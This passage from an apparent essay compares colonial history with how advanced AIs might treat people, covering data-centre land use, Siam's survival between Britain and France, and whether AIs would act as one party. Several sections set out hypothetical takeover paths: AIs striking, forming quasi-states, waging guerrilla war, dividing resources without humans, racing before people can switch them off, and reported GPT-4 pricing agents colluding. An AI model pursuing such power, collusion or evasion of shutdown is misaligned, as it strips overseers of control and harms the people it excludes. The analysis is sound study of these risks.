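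The blogger Masley, in *Data center land use issues are fake*, estimates that all American data centres will occupy about 1,400 square miles by 2028, equal to 0.3% of the country's prime farmland, and that the buildings will cover only 25 square miles of this. He is right that the country is not about to run out of land, but data centres can have much larger local effects. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports that they used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban households, and that the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028.

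### Farmers who sell

Data centres already compete with farms for land. CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says* reports that many of the largest new ones are being built on former farmland or desert. But developers usually buy the land. In one Pennsylvania county, 96 families sold them 1,700 acres for $586 million, according to AgWeb's *Land Rush*. That is about $345,000 an acre, about eighty times the average price of American farmland.

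Optimists hope AI will acquire what it wants through sales like these, and the sellers did very well. The price also shows how easily computing companies can outbid farmers. A tenant gets nothing when the owner sells a field, and if enough fields were sold for computing, people far away would pay more for food. These sales are a very small version of the future Barnett was asked about, in which AIs lawfully buy up farmland. They do little harm now because they cover so little land.

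### How far AI could grow on Earth

Data centres' small share of electricity use today is a poor guide to the distant future if demand keeps growing. The IEA expects their electricity use to double roughly between 2025 and 2030. If it kept doubling every five years, it would reach a hundred times the world's current electricity use in a little over sixty years. Nobody can forecast that far ahead, and use might grow much faster if AIs built their own power stations.

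Solar farms producing that much power would cover about a fifth of the world's land. Deserts, bare rock and other barren ground also make up about a fifth, so in principle AI could grow several thousandfold without taking any farmland. Today's developers seldom build far from towns because, as Masley points out, data centres need large and reliable power grids. An AI that could build its own grid would have more choice of sites, though farmland might still be cheaper to build on.

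Reactors would need much less land than solar panels, but they would add heat. If AI's reactors released about a hundred times as much energy as people use today, the heat would warm the planet by around 3°C, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. People could then lose harvests even if the AI took none of their farmland, as Native Californians lost their salmon. An AI that wanted much more energy than that would have a strong reason to move its industry into space, where it could get rid of the heat more easily.

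### Room for eight billion people

The critic who doubted Barnett's hopes for a settlement used Bangladesh's population density to estimate how much land people need. At about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8.2 billion people would need about 6.3 million square kilometres, which is 4.2% of the world's land, or about 6% of its habitable land. The critic's higher figure is therefore about right if ice sheets and deserts don't count.

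The critic treats this 4% as room for housing and counts farms separately. But more than half of Bangladesh is farmland, and the country grows nearly all its rice, though it imports most of its wheat and cooking oil. So the 4% already includes land that grows a good deal of food. Few places, however, have soil and water as good as the Ganges delta's, so the world could not feed itself on so little land.

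Much of today's farmland is pasture or grows animal feed. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek calculated in 2018 that if everyone gave up animal products, food production would need about three-quarters less land. Farming's share of the world's land would fall from a third to about 8%. People could therefore live on much less land than they use now, but, as the critic says, the change would take many years.

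In Barnett's illustration, people live well on 0.01% of all resources. On today's Earth, that share of the land is about 15,000 square kilometres, roughly the area that generating data centres' electricity will take in 2030. Fitting everyone into it would mean 550,000 people per square kilometre, more than ten times the density of Manila. Barnett had in mind a share of a vastly larger economy, so 0.01% could be generous once the economy has grown that much but fatal if people were limited to it near the start of that growth.

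### The price of Earth's sunlight

In the very long run, an AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors. In 2013 Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how self-copying machines could take Mercury apart for materials in 31 years, with each batch of collectors powering the construction of the next. If the collectors surrounded the Sun completely and the AI did nothing to help, Earth would go dark. Most of the dimming would come in the last few years of construction. The land would freeze within months, and the oceans over centuries.

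Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so an AI could leave people their daylight and still collect almost all the rest. How much light it would give up in practice depends on how it arranges the collectors. The second and third rows of the table assume a single layer of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

| How the AI spares Earth's light | Share of the Sun's output it gives up |
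|---|---|
| It catches everything except the light that would reach Earth | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Collectors move aside as Earth passes | About 1 part in 70,000 |
| It leaves a permanent gap along the plane of Earth's orbit | About 0.7% |

A calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the share of sunlight lost through a permanent gap far lower, at about 0.004%, but it treats the Sun as a single point. Light reaches Earth from the whole face of the Sun, which is 109 times as wide as Earth, so the gap has to be much wider than it assumes. More collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that passed through the gap and missed Earth.

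The collectors' heat is a bigger problem. The same calculation assumes that about two-thirds of the energy they catch becomes waste heat. If that heat spread evenly, Earth would receive about two-thirds more energy than it now gets from the Sun, which would make it uninhabitable. The AI would have to point its radiators away from Earth as well as leave a gap for sunlight. This would probably take few of its resources, but it would have to care enough to do it.

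Yudkowsky doubts that an AI would leave Earth its sunlight just because that sunlight is only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, and says that Arnault would refuse. A stranger who asked might well get nothing, but very rich people do give away far more than $77. Even a slight concern for humans could therefore be enough for an AI to leave Earth its sunlight, though the calculation can't show whether an AI would have that concern.

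### Why the early years may matter more

The critic worries that in the early years, while an AI was still confined to Earth, leaving land for people and limiting pollution would slow its growth. Because the universe is expanding, any delay would put some distant resources out of reach forever.

This loss from delay is real but tiny. If the AI's industry doubled every year and was limited by land, leaving people the third of the world's land that they farm would set it back by about seven months. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that each year of delay puts out of reach about one five-billionth of the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Seven months of delay would lose about one part in nine billion, which is even less than the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

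An AI that cared only about its final total, and was sure of getting it, would therefore lose almost nothing by waiting. The critic's argument is stronger if the AI is impatient or its position is insecure. Seven months could matter a great deal if a rival AI were only six months behind, or if people might still find a way to switch the AI off.

### Territory as a place to stop

If AIs were indifferent to land, a conflict with them could also be harder to limit. Goldstein suggests that AIs might care less about territory than about information and control of the internet. That would remove one reason for war, but it would also mean the two sides couldn't limit a war by agreeing to stop at a border.

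He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies keep wars limited. Schelling pointed out that a shoreline makes a good limit because nobody can cross the water by a small step and pretend nothing has changed, while on land each advance is only a little further than the last. In the Korean War, China and the United States fought each other on the Korean peninsula but did not try to conquer each other's territory. The Biobío River was a similar limit in Chile, where Spaniards and Mapuche could both tell when someone had crossed it.

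Distance also makes human enemies more likely to leave each other alone, because armies usually weaken as they move further from home. Goldstein sees no obvious equivalent for AIs. An AI that could copy itself to computers on another continent might be just as strong there.

His argument works best for AIs scattered across many rented computers. An AI that depended on a site like Hyperion would have something like a territory, with buildings and power plants to lose. But the site would be in Louisiana, surrounded by people and supplied through their pipelines, so no border would separate the AI's land from theirs. This helps explain why Goldstein suggests giving AIs Antarctica. A desert might suit them better, though, since much of Antarctica gets no sunlight for months at a time.

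### Different horizons

Optimists who point out that data centres use a tiny share of land are describing the present, when AI also still needs people to keep it running. Barnett's 0.01% figure applies to a much later time, when an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but people might have no way to make it give up even that.

The critic worries most about the years when an AI could run its own mines, factories and power stations but had not yet moved much of its industry off the Earth. People would hold a large share of what it wanted and would no longer be protected by its need for them. The bargaining model implies that the AI would then leave people their land only if it would lose more by taking the land than it would gain. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to be able to win a fight by that stage, so the Sun's vast energy does little to reassure them.

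Nobody knows how long that period would last. Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of 31 years covers only the work on Mercury, and an AI would first have to build enough industry to begin. Even a much shorter period could be long enough for great harm, since California's Native population fell by about three-quarters in the twelve years after gold was discovered there.

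## How rivalry among colonizers helped and harmed weaker states

A strong power that wanted a weaker people's land sometimes left it alone because of how a rival might respond. The rival could sell the weaker side guns or become its ally. Two rivals could also agree to keep out of a territory to avoid sharing a border. But rivalry also gave each of them a reason to seize land before the other did.

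Burma lost its independence to Britain, while neighbouring Siam (now Thailand) lost a great deal of land but kept its king and government. According to *A Survival Diplomacy for Small Nations* (Chen, 2023), Burma's king, Thibaw, secretly gave France trading, mining and railway rights in 1885 in return for protection. That November British troops took his capital, and Britain soon annexed the country. Britain was also quarrelling with him over a timber company, but his search for an ally helped persuade it not to wait.

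### Siam between Britain and France

By the 1890s Britain held Burma and much of the Malay Peninsula, and France held Vietnam and Cambodia. French politicians also wanted the Siamese-controlled land east of the Mekong River, partly because they hoped to trade with southern China along the river. In late 1892 Siam offered never to cede territory without Britain's approval if Britain would defend Siam, but Britain refused. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) shows from British and French archives that the Foreign Office advised Siam to give France the east bank "and save the rest".

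In July 1893 two French gunboats forced their way past Siamese forts and up the river to Bangkok. France demanded the east bank of the Mekong and three million francs, and blockaded the coast until Siam agreed. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, told his envoy to "dispel any idea" that Britain would help defend the city. But he threatened war when he thought France was about to take Battambang and Siem Reap, two provinces much closer to Bangkok. Jeshurun credits this threat with saving both provinces for Siam.

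That August, Rosebery told the prime minister that French control of Siam would put "another great military Power on our Eastern frontier" and that French tariffs would ruin a trade that Britain nearly monopolized. He wanted France to join in guaranteeing Siam's independence, but France did not agree. In March 1895 his successor, Lord Kimberley, had 130 Gurkha soldiers occupy Mong Sing, a town on the east bank of the upper Mekong, so that Britain would have something to offer in exchange.

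Britain and France made their deal in January 1896. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, a dispatch from the American ambassador in Paris, contains the text. Each power agreed not to send forces into the valley of the Menam, the main river of central Siam, without the other's consent, not to seek privileges there that the other could not share, and not to help a third power intervene. Britain also gave up Mong Sing.

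Siam took no part in the talks. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, gave Britain's reasons in a published despatch, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*. He wrote that nearly all of Britain's trade with Siam passed through the valley, and that investors needed to know the valley would not change hands. He insisted that Britain also recognized Siam's right to the rest of its territory. Siam's legation in London tested this within weeks by advertising for Englishmen to serve as commissioners near the French border. The Foreign Office would not allow it, and one official asked how Britain would react to a French commissioner in Siam's Malay states.

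In the 1904 *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides*, Britain and France recognized each other's influence on opposite sides of Siam's Chao Phraya valley. Siam gave Battambang and Siem Reap to France in 1907, and gave Britain its rights over four Malay states in 1909. In return, Britain gave up legal jurisdiction over its subjects in Siam and lent Siam £4 million for a railway, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Anglo-Siamese Negotiations 1900-1909*.

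Rivalry among colonizers saved Siam's independence, but Hopper estimates in *Why Thailand was never colonized* that Siam ceded about 40% of its territory between 1893 and 1909. Most people there were Lao, Khmer or Malay, and they only passed from Siam's imperial rule to that of another empire.

### How much was diplomacy and how much was luck

Hopper gives two kings much of the credit for Siam's independence. Mongkut opened Siam to British trade in 1855, on terms that were poor for Siam, instead of fighting. His son Chulalongkorn built schools, modern courts, a standing army and a central bureaucracy, and hired a Belgian legal adviser because Belgium was not one of the powers threatening him. Hopper argues that these reforms took away the excuse that Siam needed Europeans to civilize it.

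But Burma's King Mindon also built telegraph lines and modern schools, and Britain still annexed his country under his successor. Hopper answers that Mindon started too late, after Britain had begun its conquest. Salisbury's despatch is a bigger problem for this explanation, because he justified the deal by trade, investment and tariffs and did not mention Siam's reforms.

Even Jeshurun's European sources suggest that Siam had some influence on how Britain and France settled its future, although, as he stresses, they negotiated without consulting it. In July 1894 Britain's acting representative in Bangkok reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating a French protectorate. Jeshurun thinks the Foreign Office suspected Siamese officials of feeding the representative stories to frighten Britain. Kimberley was alarmed anyway and warned France. That December the legation said Siam would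 ask both powers to take it under their guidance. Jeshurun counts these "thinly disguised threats" among Kimberley's reasons for forcing a decision.

Chen's middle position seems the most convincing. The balance between the great powers set the limits, and Siam worked within them, partly by playing on Britain's fear of Germany and Russia. Siam was lucky to lie between two empires that did not want a shared border. But if it had refused to give up any land, or had fallen into civil war, one of them might well have intervened. The publisher's summary of Tuck's *The French Wolf and the Siamese Lamb* describes a narrow escape from French colonialists who wanted the whole kingdom.

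### Where Menelik's rifles came from

Ethiopia survived the same decade by winning a war with weapons that rival Europeans had sold it. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources* says Emperor Menelik II, who came to power in 1889, bought arms from Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* says Russia wanted to help a fellow Orthodox Christian country and France wanted to hold back Italy. Italy sold him rifles while it still hoped to make him a client ruler.

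Italy then claimed that an 1889 treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate. The Amharic text allowed Menelik to use Italy's diplomats to deal with other countries, while the Italian text required him to. When relations broke down, he bought more guns elsewhere. The blog Weapons and Warfare reports a rough estimate that his army may have had 100,000 breech-loading rifles by 1896.

On 1 March 1896, Menelik's Ethiopian army defeated an Italian force of about 17,000 at Adwa. The Ethiopians had at least four times as many men, and they killed about 6,000 of the Italian force and captured more than 3,000. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that October but kept its neighbouring colony, Eritrea.

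Other Africans suffered from this supply of guns, as Menelik's armies also conquered kingdoms to the south, including Wolaita in 1894 and Kaffa in 1897. His lords acquired rifles and even machine guns, and Caulk (1972), in *Firearms and princely power in Ethiopia in the nineteenth century*, concludes that this reinforced the old division of power among them.

Ethiopia lost its protection when rivalries among the European powers changed. In 1906 Britain, France and Italy agreed, without Ethiopia, on the interests each would protect there if the country broke up. By 1935 Britain and France feared Hitler and wanted Mussolini's help against him. As Italy prepared to invade, they stopped selling arms to both sides, which hurt only Ethiopia because Italy made its own. Italy attacked in October with aircraft and soon used poison gas, and its troops entered Addis Ababa in May 1936. Ethiopians kept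 fighting, but Britain sent forces to help them only after Italy joined the war on Germany's side in 1940. Emperor Haile Selassie returned to Addis Ababa in 1941.

### The rush for Africa

Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when Ethiopia and Liberia were almost the only independent states left. They hurried because a rival might get there first, as happened at Douala, in Cameroon. Its rulers had been asking for British protection for years, but when a British consul arrived to arrange it in July 1884, they had signed a treaty with a German envoy a few days earlier. That winter, fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin and agreed that a power claiming new land on the coast had to tell the others and establish some authority there.

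Historians have explained the rush for African colonies in several ways. In 1902 J. A. Hobson blamed investors looking for somewhere to put their money, but far more British capital went to places like the United States and Argentina than to the new colonies. Robinson and Gallagher traced the rush to Britain's occupation of Egypt in 1882. Britain wanted to protect the Suez Canal and the route to India, and the occupation led France to seek compensation elsewhere. Other historians emphasize France's wish to restore its prestige after Prussia defeated it in 1871, or politics inside Germany. Quinine, steamboats and machine guns also made conquest easier.

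These explanations show why anyone wanted parts of Africa, but not as clearly why so many governments took so much of it so quickly, including deserts that few people expected to be profitable. Each government also feared that a rival would take the land first and shut out its merchants.

Suppose Britain and France would each earn 3 from trading with an independent territory. If one country seized the whole territory, it would earn 4 and the other would earn nothing. If they divided it, each would earn 2. The table shows Britain's returns, and France's are the same with the names reversed.

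| | Sharing a border costs nothing | Sharing a border costs each side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither seizes it** | 3 | 3 |
| **Only Britain seizes it** | 4 | 2 |
| **Only France seizes it** | 0 | −2 |
| **They divide it** | 2 | 0 |

When the border costs nothing to guard, Britain does better by seizing land whatever France does. The same is true for France, so both seize land and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by leaving the territory independent. When the border is expensive to guard, Britain does better by leaving the territory independent if France does too, but by taking a share if France moves in. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other will stay out. Britain and France gave each other this assurance over central Siam.

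Rivals could also avoid a race by agreeing on who would get what. European states never went to war with each other over African land during the partition, largely because they kept making such deals. In August 1890 Britain accepted a French protectorate over Madagascar in exchange for French acceptance of a British protectorate over Zanzibar. Madagascar's rulers had long used British help to hold off France, and French troops conquered the island five years after the deal.

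Officials treated the agreements on Africa and Siam as the same kind of business. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, a member asked in February 1896 whether the declaration on Siam was fully binding. George Curzon, a junior minister, said it was, and cited the 1890 agreement as a precedent for its form. In the Siam declaration, Britain and France promised to stay out of central Siam, and another article appointed commissioners to divide land west of the lower Niger, in West Africa.

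### When rivals preferred a neutral neighbour

Siam's government could carry out its decisions. When it gave up a province, its officials left, and when it promised foreign traders equal treatment, it could enforce the promise. In much of Africa, European agents collected treaties from many separate rulers, and each treaty gave one power a claim to use against the others. But a strong central government did not guarantee independence, since France conquered Madagascar even though it had one.

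For rivalry to protect a weaker state, the rivals also had to be fairly evenly matched and willing to confront each other. Siam lost the land east of the Mekong to France because Britain would not fight for it. But evenly matched powers can also keep their balance by taking equal shares of a weaker state, as Russia, Prussia and Austria tried to do when they divided Poland between 1772 and 1795.

A buffer state probably depended most on its neighbours preferring it to a shared border. That preference varied even within Siam's region. The Indian government had wanted a neutral strip along the upper Mekong, but in 1896 Britain accepted a border with France in that remote area, while keeping France away from Bangkok. Afghanistan, between Russia and British India, was another buffer. Ethiopia was not, because it relied on its own army and on rival powers' willingness to arm it. With so few cases,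 these conditions are only a reasonable guess at what mattered.

### Rival developers, governments and AIs

People already benefit from competition among AI companies, as Menelik did from competition among arms sellers. If one company offers bad terms, a customer or a small country can try another. But a developer may also hurry because it fears a less careful rival will build advanced AI first, much as Britain and Germany hurried to Douala. Thompson says the American and Chinese governments have a strong incentive to race towards advanced AI. If each expects the winner to keep most of the gains, racing will look better to both, even if they would prefer that neither raced.

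An agreement between the leaders could slow such a race, which might be very valuable if the race is dangerous. It could also leave everyone else in the position of Siam in January 1896, when it learned what two stronger powers had decided about it. The leaders might limit the risks and still divide the profits and power among themselves.

Hopes that rivalry among AIs themselves would help people are more speculative. Thompson expects people who can move between rival AIs to get better treatment, but only if the AIs do not collude and none far outgrows the rest. Lowenstein, who doubts that competition among AIs would save people, said in a Hoover Institution interview that policymakers should think about dramatically slowing or halting AI development.

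For rivalry to protect people as it protected Siam, each AI would have to prefer leaving something under human control to fighting over it or dividing it. Land and energy are easy to divide, so AIs might split them as European powers split Africa. A chip factory that several AIs depended on might be more like Siam's Menam valley, which Britain and France agreed to leave independent. Half a factory may be useless, and each AI could fear another controlling all of it. They might then let people run it and sell to everyone on equal terms, at least until one of them could build its own.

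People would also need to keep their side of such a bargain. Siam had one king, but the world has nearly 200 governments, and any of them could make a separate deal with one AI for help against its neighbours. The balance among AIs might not last long. Britain and France were evenly matched enough to keep each other out of central Siam for decades, but an AI that learned to improve itself faster than its rivals might pull ahead within months.

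## Whether AIs would act as one party

Britain and France bargained over Siam as two governments, each able to answer for its own officials and soldiers. Much writing about AI imagines a simpler case, in which AI is like a single foreign people that arrives all at once and has one policy towards humans. The best-known version is in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had described advanced AI in 2024 as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

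Amodei's country of geniuses is a model that outdoes Nobel prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies could do unrelated jobs or collaborate as people do. His 2024 essay is about the good such a country might do. In the 2026 essay, he asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser when 50 million of these geniuses appear somewhere in about 2027. He would want to know whether the country was hostile and could dominate the world, whether terrorists could hire its people, and whether a dictator or a company controlled it. Even if the country only traded peacefully, he would worry about mass unemployment elsewhere.

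The image of AI as a country of geniuses suits officials, who are used to assessing foreign powers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, Amodei writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He wants governments to be able to block the release of models that fail third-party safety tests, much as they regulate aircraft.

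But a country normally has a government that decides its policy, and Amodei doesn't assume that the geniuses would have one. He says their motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. If they were working for terrorists or a dictator, the hostile party would be the people they worked for.

Whether AIs would form a party of their own also matters to the optimists' argument. Assadi guesses from colonial history that AIs are more likely to dispossess people if a very powerful and sharply separate AI society suddenly meets ours. He thinks this is less likely if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also employ people.

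AIs might act together because they want the same outcome, because they see themselves as one group, or because each would gain by leaving people out. Evidence for one of these reasons may not be evidence for the others.

### Sides that mix people and AIs

Rival companies build today's AIs, and many other organisations use them. If a hospital and an insurer each used an AI to argue over a bill, the hospital's AI would be on the same side as the hospital's staff. Barnett expects future conflicts to look more like this, with people, AIs and mixed groups competing, rather than all humans on one side and all AIs on the other.

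He bases this partly on how power is usually distributed. Wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but a single individual, nation or company rarely has more than 80% of the total. A critic suggested also considering species, among which humans have nearly all the power. Neither comparison settles whether AIs would act as one party, because choosing between them means deciding whether AIs are more like many separate parties or a single species.

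Assadi asks why a war would set AIs against humans rather than set mixed coalitions against each other or, once people mattered less, coalitions of AIs alone. He sees no alien culture that would unite the AIs. He writes that most leading models seem to have values much closer to his own than the average person's are. Those models learned from human writing, and companies trained them to be helpful, so his observation is good evidence about the AIs of early 2026 but weaker evidence about their successors.

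Amodei doubts that a balance of power among AIs would keep people safe. If some weapons favour the attacker, a few hostile AIs could do enormous damage even if most AIs helped people defend themselves. In a conflict with humans and AIs on both sides, people could also join the winning side and still end up under its control, as most of Cortés's allies did.

### Copies that want the same thing

The strongest reason to expect AIs to act as one party is that they can be copied. No colonizing power could send out a million identical settlers, but Amodei expects the computers used to train a model to be able to run millions of copies of it. If all the copies wanted the same thing to happen in the world, they would have little to bargain about.

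But identical copies may not share a goal in this sense. Suppose 1,000 copies could each spend 5 units of effort on a joint project, and each copy's effort would benefit every copy by 0.01, or 10 across all the copies.

| What each copy wants | Cost of joining in | Benefit it counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More resources for itself | 5 | 0.01 | Stay out |
| More resources for all the copies | 5 | 10 | Join in |

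Every copy in the first row has the same goal, "more for me", but "me" refers to a different copy each time. Barnett makes this point when he argues that copies might have conflicting interests. If each copy wanted to be the one that kept running, two of them could compete for the same chip. But a copy that wanted there to be as many paperclips as possible would not care which copy made them.

Barnett also notes that companies train the same basic model further for different purposes, so the AIs in use will vary. But Amodei argues that companies use broadly similar methods to train their models and shape their values, so those methods could fail in the same way everywhere. He adds that most AIs may derive from a handful of basic models because training is so expensive.

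Participants in online debates disagree about what goals AIs would have if training failed to give them the ones their developers intended. Some expect the goals to be more or less random, in which case two badly trained AIs would seldom share one. Others expect similar training to produce similar goals, probably crude approximations of the intended ones. Even then, the AIs might not be allies. Britain and France quarrelled over Siam because they had similar goals there.

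Copies could also communicate much faster than people, though Barnett points out that large organisations waste effort coordinating their members. He expects AIs to get better at coordination gradually, so people would notice power becoming concentrated and could respond before it went too far. A critic replied that people have noticed many dangers, including climate change and ransomware, without managing to stop them.

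### Promises between AIs

AIs with different goals would need agreements to act as one party. Some writers expect very intelligent AIs to reach them easily, because they think human negotiations fail due to people's irrationality. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational AIs would have secrets and could not always bind themselves to keep a promise.

One proposed solution is for AIs to show each other their code. Assadi thinks this would help less than one might expect, because an AI's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that even the AI doesn't understand. Another is a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties build together to enforce their agreement. But one party could hide a flaw in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to check the design. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, though not perfectly.

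Daniel Filan, interviewing Assadi on AXRP, pointed out that AIs have some advantages here. Developers can keep records of how they trained an AI, and researchers can examine its workings more easily than a brain's, so two AIs might be able to tell how alike they were. Assadi thought simulation was the most useful possibility. He said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to run a copy of that person through a thousand situations to see whether that person would defraud him.

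A developer can already run a copy of its own AI through thousands of tests, which nobody can yet do with a human brain. If AIs could check one another this way, they might prefer each other to humans as partners simply because they could predict each other better. But a rival AI would first have to hand over a copy of itself, and it might not trust anyone with that copy.

### From a shared grievance to a civil war

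AIs with nothing else in common might all resent having no rights. This possibility is one reason Barnett and Assadi want AIs to have legal rights.

A critic of Barnett thought AIs might get rights too slowly. AIs could gain a lot of real power within a few years while expecting newer models to replace them soon, so they might not be willing to wait for reform. Letting them own property might not be enough either. If they owned more than 95% of the world's capital but had no vote, governments would be strongly tempted to tax or seize it. AIs with very different goals would then have a common reason to resist human governments. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem and found the argument much more persuasive than the others for a sudden, violent takeover.

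Goldstein describes how AIs might begin to act collectively. They could start by going on strike against their employers, and then pool money for things that would benefit AIs in general, such as research on AI abilities. Next they might vote on joint decisions and pay for police to protect them from hostile people and AIs. If the police became strong enough to resist a small state, the AIs could also collect taxes by force, and would by then have many of the functions of a government. Online polls, digital currencies and cyberattacks on members who broke the rules would make these steps easier. AIs could also come to act collectively through very large companies that they ran.

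The early steps look difficult. If an AI refused to work today, its developer could retrain it or use an older version, which no employer can do with a striking worker. It would also be odd for existing AIs to pay for Goldstein's example of a shared project, research on AI abilities, because it would help create the newer models that made them obsolete. Funding it would make more sense if they expected to be upgraded themselves.

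But Goldstein doesn't think AIs would need a state to fight humans. Most wars today are civil wars, and AIs with few rights might be in the position of an oppressed ethnic group. Loosely organised AIs could fight as guerrillas. This would be most dangerous in a country whose government was already weak, and if the AIs won there, they might found their own state.

Even ethnic civil wars seldom divide people neatly along ethnic lines. Governments often recruit from the group that is rebelling, as Russia did in Chechnya, and a government facing rebel AIs would presumably have AIs of its own. How many of them stayed loyal might depend on whether they felt kinship with the rebels.

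### Whether models favour other models

A 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues gave five AI models a chance to favour AI over people. Each model chose repeatedly between a person's and a model's description of the same item, and saw every pair in both orders. The items were 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that every model picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges picked them 36% of the time.

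Żatuchin then used the study's data to test whether models preferred their own writing to other models'. If they did, each model should have chosen the AI text more often when it had written that text itself.

| | AI text chosen when it was the judge's own | AI text chosen when another model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| **Products** | 78.8% | 77.5% |
| **Research papers** | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| **Films** | 67.4% | 62.0% |

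Across all three, models favoured their own text by 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point preference but could have missed a three-point one. The models were also several generations old by late 2026.

A preference for AI writing in general, whichever company's model produced it, is more likely to reflect familiarity than the beginning of solidarity. Żatuchin cites research in which models acting as judges gave higher marks to text that was more predictable to them, no matter who had written it. Many choices had little to do with the writing. In the runs that recorded the order of the descriptions, a typical model picked the same position, first or second, for about 40% of the items even when the order was swapped.

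Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour AI as a field. When asked for open-ended advice on investments, studies, careers or start-ups, models included AI in most of their lists of recommendations, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary predictions by about 10%. Models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. This bias may simply come from enthusiastic writing about AI in the models' training data.

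Games test more directly how models treat each other. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The models showed no sign of a common policy. Google's exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their scores, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving.

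Long and Teplica (2025) had AI models play a game in which players decided how much to put into a shared pot. They told the models either that they were playing another AI or that they were playing themselves. When models thought they were playing themselves, they cooperated more in some versions of the game and less in others, so believing that the other players were copies did not reliably make them work together.

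None of these experiments asked models to side with AIs against people when much was at stake. They provide weak evidence about shared identity and almost none about whether future AIs would share goals.

### Rivals who gain by leaving people out

Kokotajlo argues in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that conquerors don't need to be united. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards while still conquering Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could likewise take over the world while competing fiercely with each other.

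He asks why local rulers did not exploit the Spaniards' quarrels. Manco Inca, who had led the siege of Cuzco in 1536, tried to do so by giving refuge to several Spaniards from the faction that had killed Pizarro. In about 1544 they murdered him, apparently hoping to earn a pardon. Both Spanish factions still answered to the king of Spain, who could pardon them, give them land or have them executed, and Manco could not match that. Rival AIs have no shared ruler like the king, and the companies and governments above them are, for now, run by people.

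AIs could also exclude people even if they had no loyalty to one another. Suppose two rival AIs and humanity were dividing 100 units of resources, and any two of the three could overpower the third. The AIs might agree to take 50 each and leave people nothing. But people could then offer one of the AIs 60 and keep 40, and the other AI would have to make a better offer. Whatever the current deal, two of the three could always do better by making a new one, so people would have a reasonable chance of ending up in the winning pair.

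That chance disappears if people add nothing to either side's strength. An AI that allied with people would be no safer from its rival, so it would have no reason to give them 40 units. The two AIs could agree to divide everything between themselves even if they hated each other. People would lose their value as allies if AIs came to control the chips, the power stations and the law.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AIs working for rivals can find a common gain. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and never told them to collude, but prices settled above the competitive level, at the customers' expense. Each agent was working for its own firm, so the agents didn't need a shared goal or a sense of being one group. In a real market, though, the extra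 profit would have gone to the firms' human owners, so the conflict would have been between owners and customers, with the AIs working for the owners.

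## What moral movements inside the stronger society achieved

Some members of colonizing societies argued that conquest or slavery was wrong even when their own side profited, and a few of them changed the law. If AIs neither needed nor feared people, their moral concern might be the only protection people had left.

### Las Casas and the New Laws of 1542

Bartolomé de las Casas took part in the Spanish conquest of the Caribbean. Like many conquerors, he held an encomienda, a grant of the labour or tribute of a group of Native people. He gave it up in 1514, later became a Dominican friar, and spent most of his life lobbying the Spanish court against the conquerors' cruelty.

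In 1542 the emperor Charles V issued the New Laws, translated in Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*. They forbade Spaniards to enslave Native people for any reason, including rebellion. Officials and monasteries had to give up their encomiendas at once. Nobody could receive a new one, and existing ones would pass to the Crown when the holder died. The laws also ordered the pearl fisheries to close if nothing else would stop divers from dying.

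Charles also had political reasons to act, since he didn't want the conquerors to become hereditary lords. Masters (2022), in *¿Por qué se decretaron las Leyes Nuevas de 1542?*, also points to a scandal at court. The Pizarros and the Almagros, rival factions among Peru's conquerors, had agents in Spain who tried to bribe the ministers governing Spanish America or marry into their families. Other ministers raised the alarm in 1541 and proposed an investigation. Masters thinks this opened the way for Las Casas, who probably became important to the reforms only in the spring of 1542. Many of the protections had already appeared in earlier decrees, but the Crown was newly determined to enforce them.

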